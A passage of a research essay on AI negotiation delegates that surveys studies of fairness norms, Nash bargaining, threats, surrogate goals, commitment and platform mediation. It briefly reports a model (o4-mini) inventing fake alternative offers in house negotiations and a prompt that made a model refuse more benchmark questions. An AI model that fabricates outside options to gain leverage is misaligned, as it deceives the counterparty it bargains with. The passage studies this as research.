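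People and models differed more in how they traded. People proposed trades that looked fair and often had them rejected. The models offered small concessions that left the other models with much of the gain, and those models usually accepted. Each trader's fallback stayed the same throughout the experiment, so it doesn't show whether the generous offers came from a norm of generosity or from caution about being refused.

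An agent can split a resource equally to avoid working out what the other side needs. In the resource-sharing game in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for identical amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds ended with a worse outcome than the agents could have reached. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally most often, in 15.9% of rounds, and GPT-5 Mini least often, in 10.7%. The two agents were working on different projects, so unequal amounts would have served both better. An instruction to "split equally" could encourage this shortcut. A designer who wants equal shares would do better to use them as the reference point and tell the delegate to look for trades that improve on them.

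Training can also remove the generosity. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a small base model often conceded too much when it met resistance. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, it conceded more selectively. In bargaining over Craigslist listings, expressions such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3% of messages. Only 0.5% of its deals failed, compared with 4.5% for a version trained only by imitation, so its firmness did not lead to fewer agreements. The 30-billion-parameter agent in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) won more than twice the gains of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. A delegate trained this way is the opposite of a fair one, and the other side can no longer rely on the mildness of an ordinary model.

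### Instructions and rewards

The easiest way to give a delegate a fairness norm is to write it into the prompt, but the model must then fill in whatever the wording omits. "Be fair" specifies neither the reference point nor the division rule, and Deck and colleagues found that the principle a model favors can change with the provider and the language of the prompt. A more precise instruction might tell the delegate to count gains from zero, disregard any loss the other side threatens to inflict, and never accept less than the 40 that its principal can earn elsewhere. This separates the reference point (zero) from the participation constraint (40). A prompt still can't guarantee that the delegate will recognize threats and do the arithmetic correctly on every turn.

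Leading the model through the analysis in fixed steps can reduce the load. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) built such a workflow and tested it with Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 on 50 hard problems of dividing items. The researchers meant to select problems with an envy-free division, one in which neither side would rather have the other's share. They rated a problem as harder when the two sides valued the items more similarly, because each side then has fewer unwanted items to give up. Envy-freeness depends only on how each side values the two shares, so it needs no disagreement point, and threats cannot change which divisions qualify. But because it ignores what each side would get without a deal, it needs a participation constraint.

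Fine-tuning replaces the instruction with examples or rewards. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained language models of different sizes as sellers, negotiating contracts with seven to ten issues against a buyer model that did not learn. A seller's reward was its own utility from the contract if a deal closed and a fixed penalty if none did, with small deductions for malformed or drawn-out negotiations. The reward did not count the buyer's gain, which is where a fairness norm could enter.

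The fixed penalty for failing to reach a deal acts as the seller's disagreement payoff. Because it is the same in every negotiation, the reward gives the seller no reason to hold out when the principal has a good outside option or to yield when the principal has a bad one. A larger penalty would make the seller accept worse terms to avoid failure. Any developer who uses such a reward is choosing a disagreement point, even if it looks like a technical setting. To train for fairness, the developer would also have to include the other side's gain in the reward, which requires knowing it. This is easy in a simulation, where the developer writes both sides' preferences, and much harder with data from real negotiations.

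The evidence on rewards is mixed. Singh (2026) reports in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* that early work on an item-division game found that training for selfish reward destroyed the symmetry between the two sides, while later work found that selfish training need not make agreements less fair.

### Searching for the egalitarian outcome

*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) presents FDHC, a system that calculates the fair price outside the language model. FDHC plays the seller of a used car in a business-school exercise. The seller cannot go below $12,500 and the buyer cannot go above $13,500. The system aims for the egalitarian solution, here the midpoint of $13,000.

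On each turn, FDHC works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the buyer's message and extracts an offer, an acceptance or a rejection.
2. The system guesses the size of the gain from the offers so far, since it does not know the buyer's limit, and computes the egalitarian outcome for that guess.
3. GPT-3.5 suggests five plausible offers. This keeps the system from proposing prices that no person would, such as one calculated to the cent.
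4. A separate network, trained by having the system play against itself, estimates where each offer would lead, and a tree search picks the most promising one.
5. GPT-3.5 writes the offer as a message.

Shea and Yu assumed that both sides have a disagreement payoff of $100, because people often refuse a deal that gives them very little. Since the payoff is the same for both, it does not affect the target. A disagreement payoff of $300 for the seller would have raised the target to $13,100.

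The network learns from a reward equal to the smaller of the two sides' gains over $100. If the seller gets less than the egalitarian outcome, the reward is the negative of that number.

| Price | Seller's part of the $1,000 | Buyer's part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,600 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| $12,900 | 400 | 600 | −300 |
| $13,000 | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| $13,100 | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| $13,400 | 900 | 100 | 0 |

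The reward is highest at the equal split but is not impartial. Missing the equal split by $100 in the seller's favor lowers the reward by 100 points, while missing it by $100 in the buyer's favor lowers it by 700. Shea and Yu intended this, because people care about their own payoff as well as about fairness. As written, though, the formula also gives a higher reward to a price of $12,600 than to one of $12,900, even though the seller does worse at $12,600 and the split is less equal.

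FDHC reached more equal outcomes in tests against six other systems, including prompted versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Human judges rated the quality of its negotiations higher and found it about as humanlike as GPT-4. These results come from one exercise about one price, with models now several generations old.

The theoretical guarantees are weaker than they sound. FDHC always reaches a deal if one is possible, because on its last turn it offers to sell for $100 above its limit. A buyer who knew this could wait and pay $12,600. Shea and Yu acknowledge that reaching an equilibrium does not by itself make a negotiator robust. They also prove that the outcome is egalitarian on average if both sides estimate the gain without bias and the other side aims for an outcome that is symmetrical, efficient and monotonic. Only the egalitarian solution meets those last three conditions, so the proof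 assumes a counterpart who already aims for it.

FDHC also doesn't correct for threats. It measures gains from the walk-away prices, which change with anything that affects what a party will accept, including a threat. If the buyer could credibly make the seller lose $500 by refusing to deal, the seller would accept $12,000, and the midpoint would fall to $12,750.

### Steering agreements towards a chosen solution

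Two systems from 2026 generate the agreement directly, without a conversation. Both use a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise in many small steps. The numbers are the two sides' utilities from a possible agreement.

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* describes a system whose inputs include each side's disagreement point, budget and priorities. In the last part of the process, the system adjusts each step to reduce a penalty with three terms: falling short of the largest Nash product, leaving a side below its disagreement point, and wasting possible gains. No agreement in the tests left a side below its disagreement point. The system reached 99.45% of the efficiency that Nash's rule allows on artificial problems, 88.67% on a collection of human negotiations over items, and only 54.24% on CaSiNo, a collection of human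 dialogues about dividing camping supplies.

This system uses Nash's rule with a threat point, but the disagreement points are inputs, so a designer could replace them with others, such as (0, 0). An equal-split baseline would take more work, because the system uses a single pair of numbers as both the reference point and the participation constraint. If the total is 100 and A can earn 70 alone, the system would need to set A's minimum at 70 but measure A's gains from 50.

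Singh's system, which shares an author with the first, is designed to steer towards three conditions. Each side must get more than its outside option, each must get at least a proportional share (for two parties, normally half the value each places on everything being divided), and the gap between their utilities must not exceed 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system met the first condition in at least 99.7% of cases and stayed within 0.009 of the proportional share on average. Its shortfall from the proportional share was up to 70 times smaller than that of Nash's solution, and its total welfare was at most 3% lower.

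Part of that improvement may come from how Singh measures it. His system recommends a pair of utilities and is scored on that pair directly, while the Nash solution has to choose from divisions of whole items. If two people both want a single tent, a utility of 0.5 each looks ideal, but they can't both get 0.5 without a coin toss or a payment. Singh reports that converting recommendations into real divisions almost never pushes a side below its outside option, but this finding applies when both outside options are zero, the easiest level to meet.

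The conditions can also contradict one another. If both sides value everything alike, their utilities add up to 1, and a cap of 0.15 on the gap between them limits each to 0.575. If A could get 0.7 elsewhere, it would have to accept less than its outside option or exceed the cap. Any system that enforces both a participation constraint and a cap on the gap needs a rule for which takes priority when they conflict.

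Both systems are neutral advisers with access to information about both sides, whereas a delegate knows its own principal's preferences and has to infer the other side's from the conversation. A designer could have such a system set the target and a language model argue for it, which is how FDHC divides the work.

A simpler option is to let the model bargain freely and check the result before anyone signs. Liang and Xu found that the weakest models accepted contracts on which one side lost money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the strongest. They recommend an automatic profit check for the weak models, which would enforce the participation constraint with ordinary code. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes verifying that agents' messages follow a negotiation protocol, but this does not show whether a split is fair. Code could also reject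 any split outside a permitted range, but it would rely on the delegate's own estimate of the total and would not catch an error in that estimate.

### Surrogate goals

None of these methods addresses how a model responds to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* is the closest test, and it changed those responses without trying to make the terms fairer. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its delegate to draw threats away from what the principal cares about. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can make his delegate care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and if the delegate refuses, Bob's business is unharmed.

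In the 100-unit example, A could threaten to burn 5 units instead of spending them to make B lose 40, and B's delegate would treat the burning as a 40-unit loss to B. If the talks fail, A still ends at −5, but B ends at 0 instead of −40. Like simulated conflict, this is a safe Pareto improvement that doesn't change how the 100 units are divided.

The researchers compared four ways to install the goal:

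- A prompt explains the idea and gives examples of the different kinds of threat.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to answer a threat to burn money as it would have answered the ordinary threat.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether a message contains a threat to burn money, has it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one, and then asks for a response. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model that responds never sees the original.
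- The last method is the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario came with the ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often the models gave in. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are all old by now.

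Fine-tuning made responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the plain prompt did far worse. Unlike the prompt, fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on GPT-4's.

The three-step procedure had the smallest side effects. To test whether the models had begun to protect banknotes even when no one was making a threat, the researchers wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons. Responses shifted by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points under the three-step procedure and about 9 under fine-tuning. Under the plain prompt, they shifted by a little over 5 points when the model could reason first and more than 10 when it could not. The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general benchmarks,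 apparently because it refused more questions. But under the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 refused so many rewriting requests that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

Before any of these changes, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as frequently as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to get a stable response to copy. Designers of fair delegates therefore cannot assume that a delegate's settlements reflect a threat in the way Nash's model describes, or that removing the threat point from its instructions will make it indifferent to threats.

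The three-step procedure suggests a way to build a delegate that is indifferent to threats. The first step would look for threats to harm, the second would delete them from the message, and the third would bargain over what was left in a fresh conversation. A threat that the model never sees cannot affect its offer. The surrogate-goal experiment did not test this, and its task was easier. Its scenarios contained threats of a known form, whereas a real delegate would have to separate threats from outside options, including cases like the airline that might abandon its purpose-built terminal. The models also only had to choose between giving in and refusing, and the researchers note that it is less clear how to translate a threat when the target has more ways to respond. The other side could still carry out a deleted threat, and the principal would then bear the loss of 40 that a surrogate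 goal would have prevented.

### What developers tell models about the other side

Model developers publish rules of their own, which apply before a principal writes any instructions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. Claude acts for its principals, defined as Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model and the users, but it should still care about the wellbeing of other people in the conversation. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests.

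OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, has a similar implication for a different reason. The 2025 version limits the assistant to goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec, and rules out pursuing others as ends in themselves. A model that decided on its own to give up part of its user's gain for the sake of equality would be adopting a prohibited goal.

Under both documents, a model should not become a fair delegate unprompted, but a principal may ask for one. A delegate that offers equal gains because its firm wants it to is carrying out the firm's wishes. The line against representing the other party is less clear, because the documents restrict a delegate's reasons for using a formula rather than the formula itself. Nash's product includes the other side's gain as a factor, and a loyal delegate can maximise the product to predict what the other side will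 accept. The same calculation would count as representing the other party if the delegate gave that gain weight for the other party's sake.

Honesty towards the other side has a more direct effect on the terms. In the house negotiations, o4-mini invented alternative offers 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. A false outside option raises a party's share under nearly every rule that counts outside options, so an honest delegate gives up one kind of unearned leverage whatever its objective. Honesty and consideration don't determine how a delegate should respond to the other side's threats, or whether it should make full use of its principal's real advantage.

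A harder case is a business that installs a fairness norm in a delegate its customers use. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses restrict and adjust what Claude does for users but forbids them to turn it against those users. A marketplace seems to be allowed to have its delegates always propose equal gains if it tells its customers so. If it hides the norm from a seller who believes the delegate is getting the best available price, the delegate is closer to working against the seller.

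## Why principals might refuse a fair delegate

Each principal picks its delegate before the talks begin. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat that choice as a game, which they call the agent design game. The principals choose which models, prompts and tools to deploy, and their payoffs are what the deployed agents later win for them. Whether any delegate has a fairness norm depends on the choices principals make in this earlier game.

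### Choosing a delegate before the talks

A and B again have 100 to divide. Working alone, A can earn 40 and B can earn nothing. Each principal can deploy a loyal delegate or a fair one. A loyal delegate measures gains relative to the outside options, settles by Nash's rule when it can, and accepts any offer that beats what its principal would get by leaving. A fair delegate asks for an equal split and holds to it. The table gives A's payoff first.

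| | B's delegate is loyal | B's delegate is fair |
|---|---|---|
| A's delegate is loyal | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |
| A's delegate is fair | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

When A's loyal delegate meets B's fair one, it accepts 50 because leaving would bring A only 40. A therefore never gains by deploying a fair delegate, and loses 20 by doing so when B's delegate is loyal. That loss cuts A's gain from dealing with B, compared with working alone, from 30 to 10.

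B, by contrast, never does worse with a fair delegate here, and gains an extra 20 when A's delegate is loyal. So B can want a fair delegate for entirely selfish reasons. A common objection is that fair delegates are not an equilibrium because each principal does best with an AI that pursues its own aims, whatever the others deploy. This is true of A but not of B.

As the outside-option principle implies, A loses much less than 20 if delay is the only cost of holding out.

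### Fairness as a commitment

B gets its extra 20 only because A can see what B's delegate will refuse. If that delegate visibly cannot accept less than 50, A settles, because 50 is more than the 40 it can earn alone. Schelling saw this advantage in being unable to back down, and B could use it to get more than 50. A delegate that could not accept less than 59 would leave A with 41, which is still more than A can earn alone, so A would settle. If B cared only about money, it would build that delegate instead of a fair one.

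A can use the same device if it moves first. Once B sees that A's delegate cannot accept less than 70, B has to choose between 30 and nothing, and a fair delegate that held out for 50 would leave B with nothing. If the two principals choose at the same time, they can commit to incompatible demands and reach no deal.

| | B's delegate is flexible | B's delegate cannot accept less than 50 |
|---|---|---|
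| A's delegate is flexible | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |
| A's delegate cannot accept less than 70 | 70, 30 | 40, 0 |
| A's delegate cannot accept less than 90 | 90, 10 | 40, 0 |

Committing to 70 without knowing B's choice is a mistake, because a flexible delegate would have given up 70 anyway and a firm one leaves A 10 worse off. Committing to 90 raises A's expected payoff if A thinks B is less than two thirds likely to hold out for 50. By the same arithmetic, B should hold out for 50 if it thinks A is less than two thirds likely to demand 90. If each side commits two thirds of the time, the talks fail in four negotiations out of nine, and A averages about 57 and B about 17.

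People who can commit seem to be less greedy than this. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) ran an ultimatum game over 12 euros, in which the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing if they failed to agree. In one version, only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum, and the proposer saw it before making an offer. A selfish responder should demand 10 euros and leave the proposer with 2, but the responders demanded about half.

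In another version, both sides committed at the same time. Proposers had nothing to gain from committing, for the same reason that 70 is a mistake for A, but they still committed, again to about half. In the late rounds, pairs in both versions shared almost all the available money, while pairs in the ordinary ultimatum game were still failing to reach some deals. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern.

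A fair delegate that insists on half therefore makes roughly the commitment that these students chose for themselves. But the proposer's fallback was only a sixth of the total, which made half easy to concede, and the experimenters made every commitment visible and irrevocable. People who can choose how firmly to bind themselves often do so weakly. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum and a cost of backing down from it. Responders commonly set the cost too low to hold them to their minimum, and proposers conceded more when the commitment was binding.

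### What the other side can see

An older experiment, reported in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), let players in an ultimatum game send a delegate. Proposers who sent one got a larger share, but responders got a smaller share when the proposer could not observe their delegate, because proposers expected such delegates to accept tough offers. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, a delegate helped whichever side sent it when the other side could observe its incentives.

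An AI delegate makes part of this easier, because B can show A the delegate's instructions or let A test a copy. But A has to believe that B will not change the instructions after the demonstration, and that B will not step in when its delegate refuses 30. If B can step in, A's best plan is to let the delegate refuse and wait for B.

Kosterina (2020), in *Delegated Bargaining*, models an opponent who makes all the offers and a principal who decides in each round whether to respond in person or leave the response to an agent who knows more about what the agreement would cost. The principal does strictly worse by deciding round by round than by handing over the negotiation permanently. The chance that the principal will bypass the agent is also one cause of delay, because the opponent may prefer to wait for a deal with the principal. In her main example, a president who sometimes sidelines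 the diplomats could gain by giving up the ability to do so.

A principal that wants to win concessions by using a fair delegate has to give up the right to overrule it. Many principals will want to keep that right for reasons unrelated to fairness.

### Objections from the stronger side

Even a principal that would accept 50 as fair may worry about getting less. Suppose A's delegate always proposes an equal split but will take any offer above 40 if the other side refuses. A hard delegate for B can hold out for 59, leaving A with 41. A then gets 29 less than it would with a loyal delegate, instead of 20 less. A can avoid this by making its delegate firm, though it loses 10 if that firmness leads to a breakdown. That loss is small, and B would lose everything, so a strong principal can be both fair and firm. A weak principal would lose far more in a breakdown.

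A may also doubt that B's delegate is as fair as it claims to be. A delegate can follow the equal-split rule exactly and still cheat by overstating its principal's costs. Checking the delegate's objective would not reveal this. A would have to check the numbers B supplied, which B usually has the most reason to keep private.

A principal may also disagree with the norm itself. If A spent years building the business that earns it 40 alone, it may see an equal split as a penalty for that work, much as the quiz winners in Vienna thought they had earned more than half of the budget. Such a principal may still accept fairness and object only to the norm that B prefers. Under Gauthier's proviso, A's 40 counts and the fair settlement is 70, so A could install a fairness norm that serves its interests.

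Some principals will want an agent that is on their side, just as a client does not expect a lawyer to weigh the opponent's welfare. A loyal delegate can still be generous when its principal tells it to be. The owner of A can win 70 and then give 20 to B or to a hospital, whereas a fair delegate makes that choice for the owner in every deal. Developers have a commercial reason to offer loyal delegates, because customers who find that a model gives their money away will switch to one that does not.

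Schelling's point about commitment weakens the argument for loyalty, because it implies that a principal who wants good terms need not want an agent with identical interests. In Kosterina's model, the opponent does better as the conflict of interest between principal and agent shrinks, so perfect loyalty can leave a principal with worse terms. But the agents in the model differ from their principals about the costs of a deal, not about fairness, so the model does not show that a fair delegate would win better terms.

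### Leverage that weaker principals would lose

The weaker side often gains from an equal split, but it may lose from other norms that designers call fair. Suppose a firm and its workers can together produce 100. If they fail to agree, the firm can hire replacements and earn 40, while the workers earn nothing. Loyal delegates settle at 70 for the firm and 30 for the workers.

Now suppose the workers can strike and keep replacements out with a picket line, which costs them 10 in savings and leaves the firm with nothing. The fallbacks become 0 for the firm and −10 for the workers, and Nash's rule gives the firm 55 and the workers 45. The table compares this split with two norms.

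| Rule | Firm | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule, no strike | 70 | 30 |
| Nash's rule, with the strike and picket line | 55 | 45 |
| Moral baseline that excludes the picket line but counts the firm's outside option | 70 | 30 |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 |

A union should welcome the equal split but refuse the moral baseline. The baseline takes away the workers' only source of bargaining strength, their ability to hurt the firm, but leaves the firm its ability to do without them. Anyone with few alternatives is in the same position, so a rule against threats can disadvantage the poor even though its wording is the same for both sides.

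It is debatable whether the baseline excludes the strike. Gauthier's proviso permits the workers to stop work, because that leaves the firm where it would be if they did not exist, with replacements and a payoff of 40. Picketing, however, pushes the firm below 40. A designer who asks a language model to find and delete threats before bargaining might well delete both, and the workers' own delegate would then have taken away their leverage before the talks began.

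Coordination could give workers some of the same strength without harming anyone. If the delegates of all the possible replacements refused any terms below half, the firm would have nobody to hire on worse terms and would lose its fallback of 40. Companies may find coordination easier than individuals do. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that a corporation can design its AIs to share information and strategies, while AIs that each serve one person's goals may struggle to act together.

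### Whom people choose to act for them

Experiments with human agents suggest what principals look for in a delegate. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had people repeatedly either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. On their account, people delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behavior. Someone who would be ashamed to keep everything may be content to have an agent do it for them, and a developer's fair AI delegate would not suit such a customer.

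In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals could keep the sharing decision or pass it to an agent, and those who kept it gave less than the agents did. If the same holds for AI, most principals who volunteer for a fair delegate will be people who would have been fair anyway.

Recipients in these experiments could not refuse what they were given. In a negotiation they can, and the evidence there is mixed. The proposers studied by Fershtman and Gneezy kept more when they used a delegate, even though the delegate did not commit them to anything. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) found the opposite in another ultimatum game. Offers were significantly higher when principals had to use agents hired from a competitive market than when they made the offers themselves. Choy and colleagues attribute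 the difference to the responder's power to refuse and the terms of the agents' contracts. An AI delegate has no pay to protect, so neither result carries over directly, and what its developer or principal rewards will matter more than delegation itself.

People also don't always choose a tough agent when theory predicts they will. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose how to pay their managers. One contract rewarded profit alone and the other added a bonus for sales. A manager with the bonus produces more, which should lead the rival to produce less, so theory predicts that both owners will pay the bonus and both will earn less as a result. The owners rarely chose it. This was reasonable, because an aggressive delegate helps only if the other side gives way, and managers facing unequal contracts did not respond as the theory predicted.

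The best recent evidence on AI delegates concerns control. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three, in the same kind of game that Qian and colleagues used. Every participant played three games, each with a different form of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advisor suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved without asking. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

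| | Share of players who preferred it | Change in group's gain, compared with people without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |
| None | 21% | |

The gains are fractions of the largest total a group could have reached, and people playing without AI averaged 0.537. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers corrected for testing three forms of help (p = 0.10), so the evidence is only suggestive. The explanation is that offers written by the AI created more joint gain than offers people wrote themselves, but players with an advisor edited or ignored its suggestions and drifted back to cautious, even-looking trades. Players who wanted no AI help mentioned trust and control, as did many who preferred the advisor.

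Part of the preference for the advisor may not hold in other settings, because the instructions did not say that the model played better than most people and each turn lasted only a minute. Still, a principal that wants to approve every move cannot use a delegate to commit itself, and it will keep adjusting the terms to fit its own sense of fairness or advantage.

Principals also have to think about how people on the other side will treat an AI. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 78 participants in Osaka bargained with each other or with GPT-5.4 over how to divide 100 points, with up to three rounds of offers and a loss from each delay. In one group, the AI's earnings affected nobody's pay. In another, they could determine a participant's pay, though participants were told only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings.

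People accepted 86.0% of the AI's unequal opening offers when its earnings went to nobody and 97.6% when they could go to a person. They accepted 85.3% of unequal offers from other people. The AI almost always offered 40, so these results only cover mildly unfair terms. They suggest that a principal whose delegate asks for a little more than half will meet less resistance if the other side thinks of the person behind the machine, because rejecting the offer would punish that person.

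The same sympathy did not raise offers. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person, 38.2 to an AI that earned for nobody, and 38.3 to an AI whose earnings could go to a person. A principal that sends an AI to bargain with people may therefore get slightly lower opening offers, and a delegate that is fair but not firm may not make up the difference.

### Delegates that are fair only to fair ones

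A principal who fears exploitation could use a conditional delegate, which applies the fair rule with counterparts that also use it and bargains loyally with everyone else. It would settle at 50 with a fair counterpart and at 70 with a loyal one, and a hard delegate could not exploit its fairness to hold it to 41.

This protects A from being cheated but does not give A a reason to be fair. B gains by deploying a fair delegate, since the fair rule gives it 50 and loyal bargaining gives it 30. So B will always meet the condition, and A will always end up with 50 instead of the 70 it would get from loyal bargaining. A benefits from the exchange only if it is sometimes in B's position or if loyal bargaining often fails. If failed talks leave A with its 40, they would have to fail more than two times in three for A to prefer a certain 50.

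Conditional delegates are also defined circularly. If A's delegate is fair whenever B's is, and B's is fair whenever A's is, then both being fair is consistent and so is both being loyal. The delegates need some way to settle on one of these outcomes, such as a rule that each begins by assuming the other will be fair. Each also has to find out what kind of delegate the other is. Reading each other's code would help, but they could not tell from the code whether a principal has given its delegate honest figures.

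Conditional fairness works best between principals who will meet again with the roles changed, such as two manufacturers who each supply the other with parts.

### Signing up in advance

Such principals could also agree to adopt the same fair delegate before they know who will be strong in which deal, as if behind a veil of ignorance. This is difficult because real firms usually have a good idea of how often they will be strong.

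Three firms that all deal with one another might consider a pact to settle at 50 each. The largest is the strong side in every negotiation, and the middle one is strong only against the smallest. The largest firm gets 70 without the pact, so it stays out. The middle firm would then have only the smallest to deal with under the pact, and it is always strong against that firm, so it stays out too. That leaves the smallest firm as the only member. Insurance markets can collapse in the same way when the lowest-risk customers leave first.

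More firms gain from joining the pact when it also ends spending on threats. Suppose that without the pact strong sides would get 65 and weak sides 25, as in the earlier example. A firm that cares only about its average then does better to join if it expects to be the strong side in fewer than 62.5% of its negotiations. If there were no such spending to end, the threshold would be half. So joint adoption should be easiest among firms of similar strength that already spend on threats against one another, and hardest in unequal relationships, where the weaker side most wants it.

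### Rules from platforms, mediators and the law

A third party can impose an arrangement that the principals would not choose. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue for intervening when principals choose their agents, and they illustrate several ways to do it. In one made-up example, two parties choose models for a contract negotiation, and one of them can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Without intervention, each earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the party that could have used it earns 3.85 and the other earns 4.62. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the party that lost its tool is slightly worse off and would not have agreed to the ban.

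They then applied the idea to a data set of bargaining games between 13 language models, all of them now old, treating each model's average result as what a principal could expect from deploying it. With no rule, the principals' best choices were Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one side and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the other. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised the total gain by about 11%. If Gemini 1.5 Flash was also allowed, there was a second stable outcome in which both sides chose it, and that outcome was worse than having no rule.

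A scheme of recommendations and vouchers did better. The platform draws a pair of models at random from a distribution it has computed, recommends one to each side, and pays a voucher only if both sides follow the advice. The total gain rose by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about a third of that increase. These figures don't show how the gain was divided, but Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could use the same method to target equal payoffs or the Nash product.

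Some promised payments never have to be made. In another of their examples, two principals must pick the same message format, but each prefers a different one. The mediator promises a bonus for a combination that would otherwise be a failure, which makes one format the best choice for both. They then coordinate, so the mediator never pays. The same method works for the choice between loyal and fair delegates. Suppose a platform allows only those two and promises A an extra 25 if A's delegate is fair and B's is loyal. A would then get 75 in that case, compared with 70 if both delegates were loyal. If B's delegate is fair, A gets 50 either way. Neither principal ever does worse with a fair delegate, so both can adopt one and the platform owes nothing. The promise works only because B's firm delegate already denies A the extra 20. The promise then removes A's remaining reason to use a loyal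 delegate, which is the hope that B's will be loyal too.

A mediator can also help when two principals have each bound their delegates to a different norm. If A's delegate would hold out for 70 and B's for 50, the mediator can toss a coin and tell both delegates to use either a 70–30 split or an even one. B would get nothing by refusing the 70–30 split, and A would fall back to 40 by refusing the even split, so neither has a reason to disobey. On average A gets 60 and B gets 40. A principal that could have had 70 for certain would still decline the mediator's help.

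Platforms that supply delegates to both buyers and sellers could set the rule for both sides. Fu and colleagues mention a bargaining agent for buyers and sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand market, as an example of AI negotiators already in use. But strong principals can leave. A accepts 50 on a platform if dealing there is worth at least 20 more than dealing elsewhere, for example because of access to customers or lower costs. A platform that needs its large sellers more than its small buyers would have little reason to risk losing those sellers.

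Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can take an advantage away from a dominant party, and suggest that a designer could require every intervention to leave nobody worse off. That requirement would rule out most fair delegates. The total in the example is fixed at 100, so moving A from 70 to 50 gives B the 20 that A loses, and compensating A in full would restore the original split. A mediator can meet the requirement only by preventing a loss, such as money spent on threats or a deal lost to a breakdown, and sharing what that saves.

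The law does not need A's consent, and A cannot avoid it by changing platforms. Kulveit thinks something of this kind is necessary. If everyone has a personal AI representative, companies and governments will have them too, with far more computing power, and he expects an individual's cheap model to lose to a corporation's expensive one. He doubts that personal AIs can do the job alone, so he calls for something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. He calls this a bet and adds that nobody has a good theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining. A fixed fairness rule would give the stronger model less room to use its skill, but the two sides would still have to agree on how large the gain is and what each could earn elsewhere, and a more capable model would have an advantage in settling those questions.

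Laws against threats would be easier to enforce than laws about how a deal is split. Extortion is already a crime in most places, and an inspector can look for a threat in a transcript without knowing what the deal was worth to either side. To enforce an equal split, the inspector would need to know both principals' true valuations. Neither kind of law binds two states whose delegates bargain over a border, so the stronger state would have to accept the limit voluntarily.
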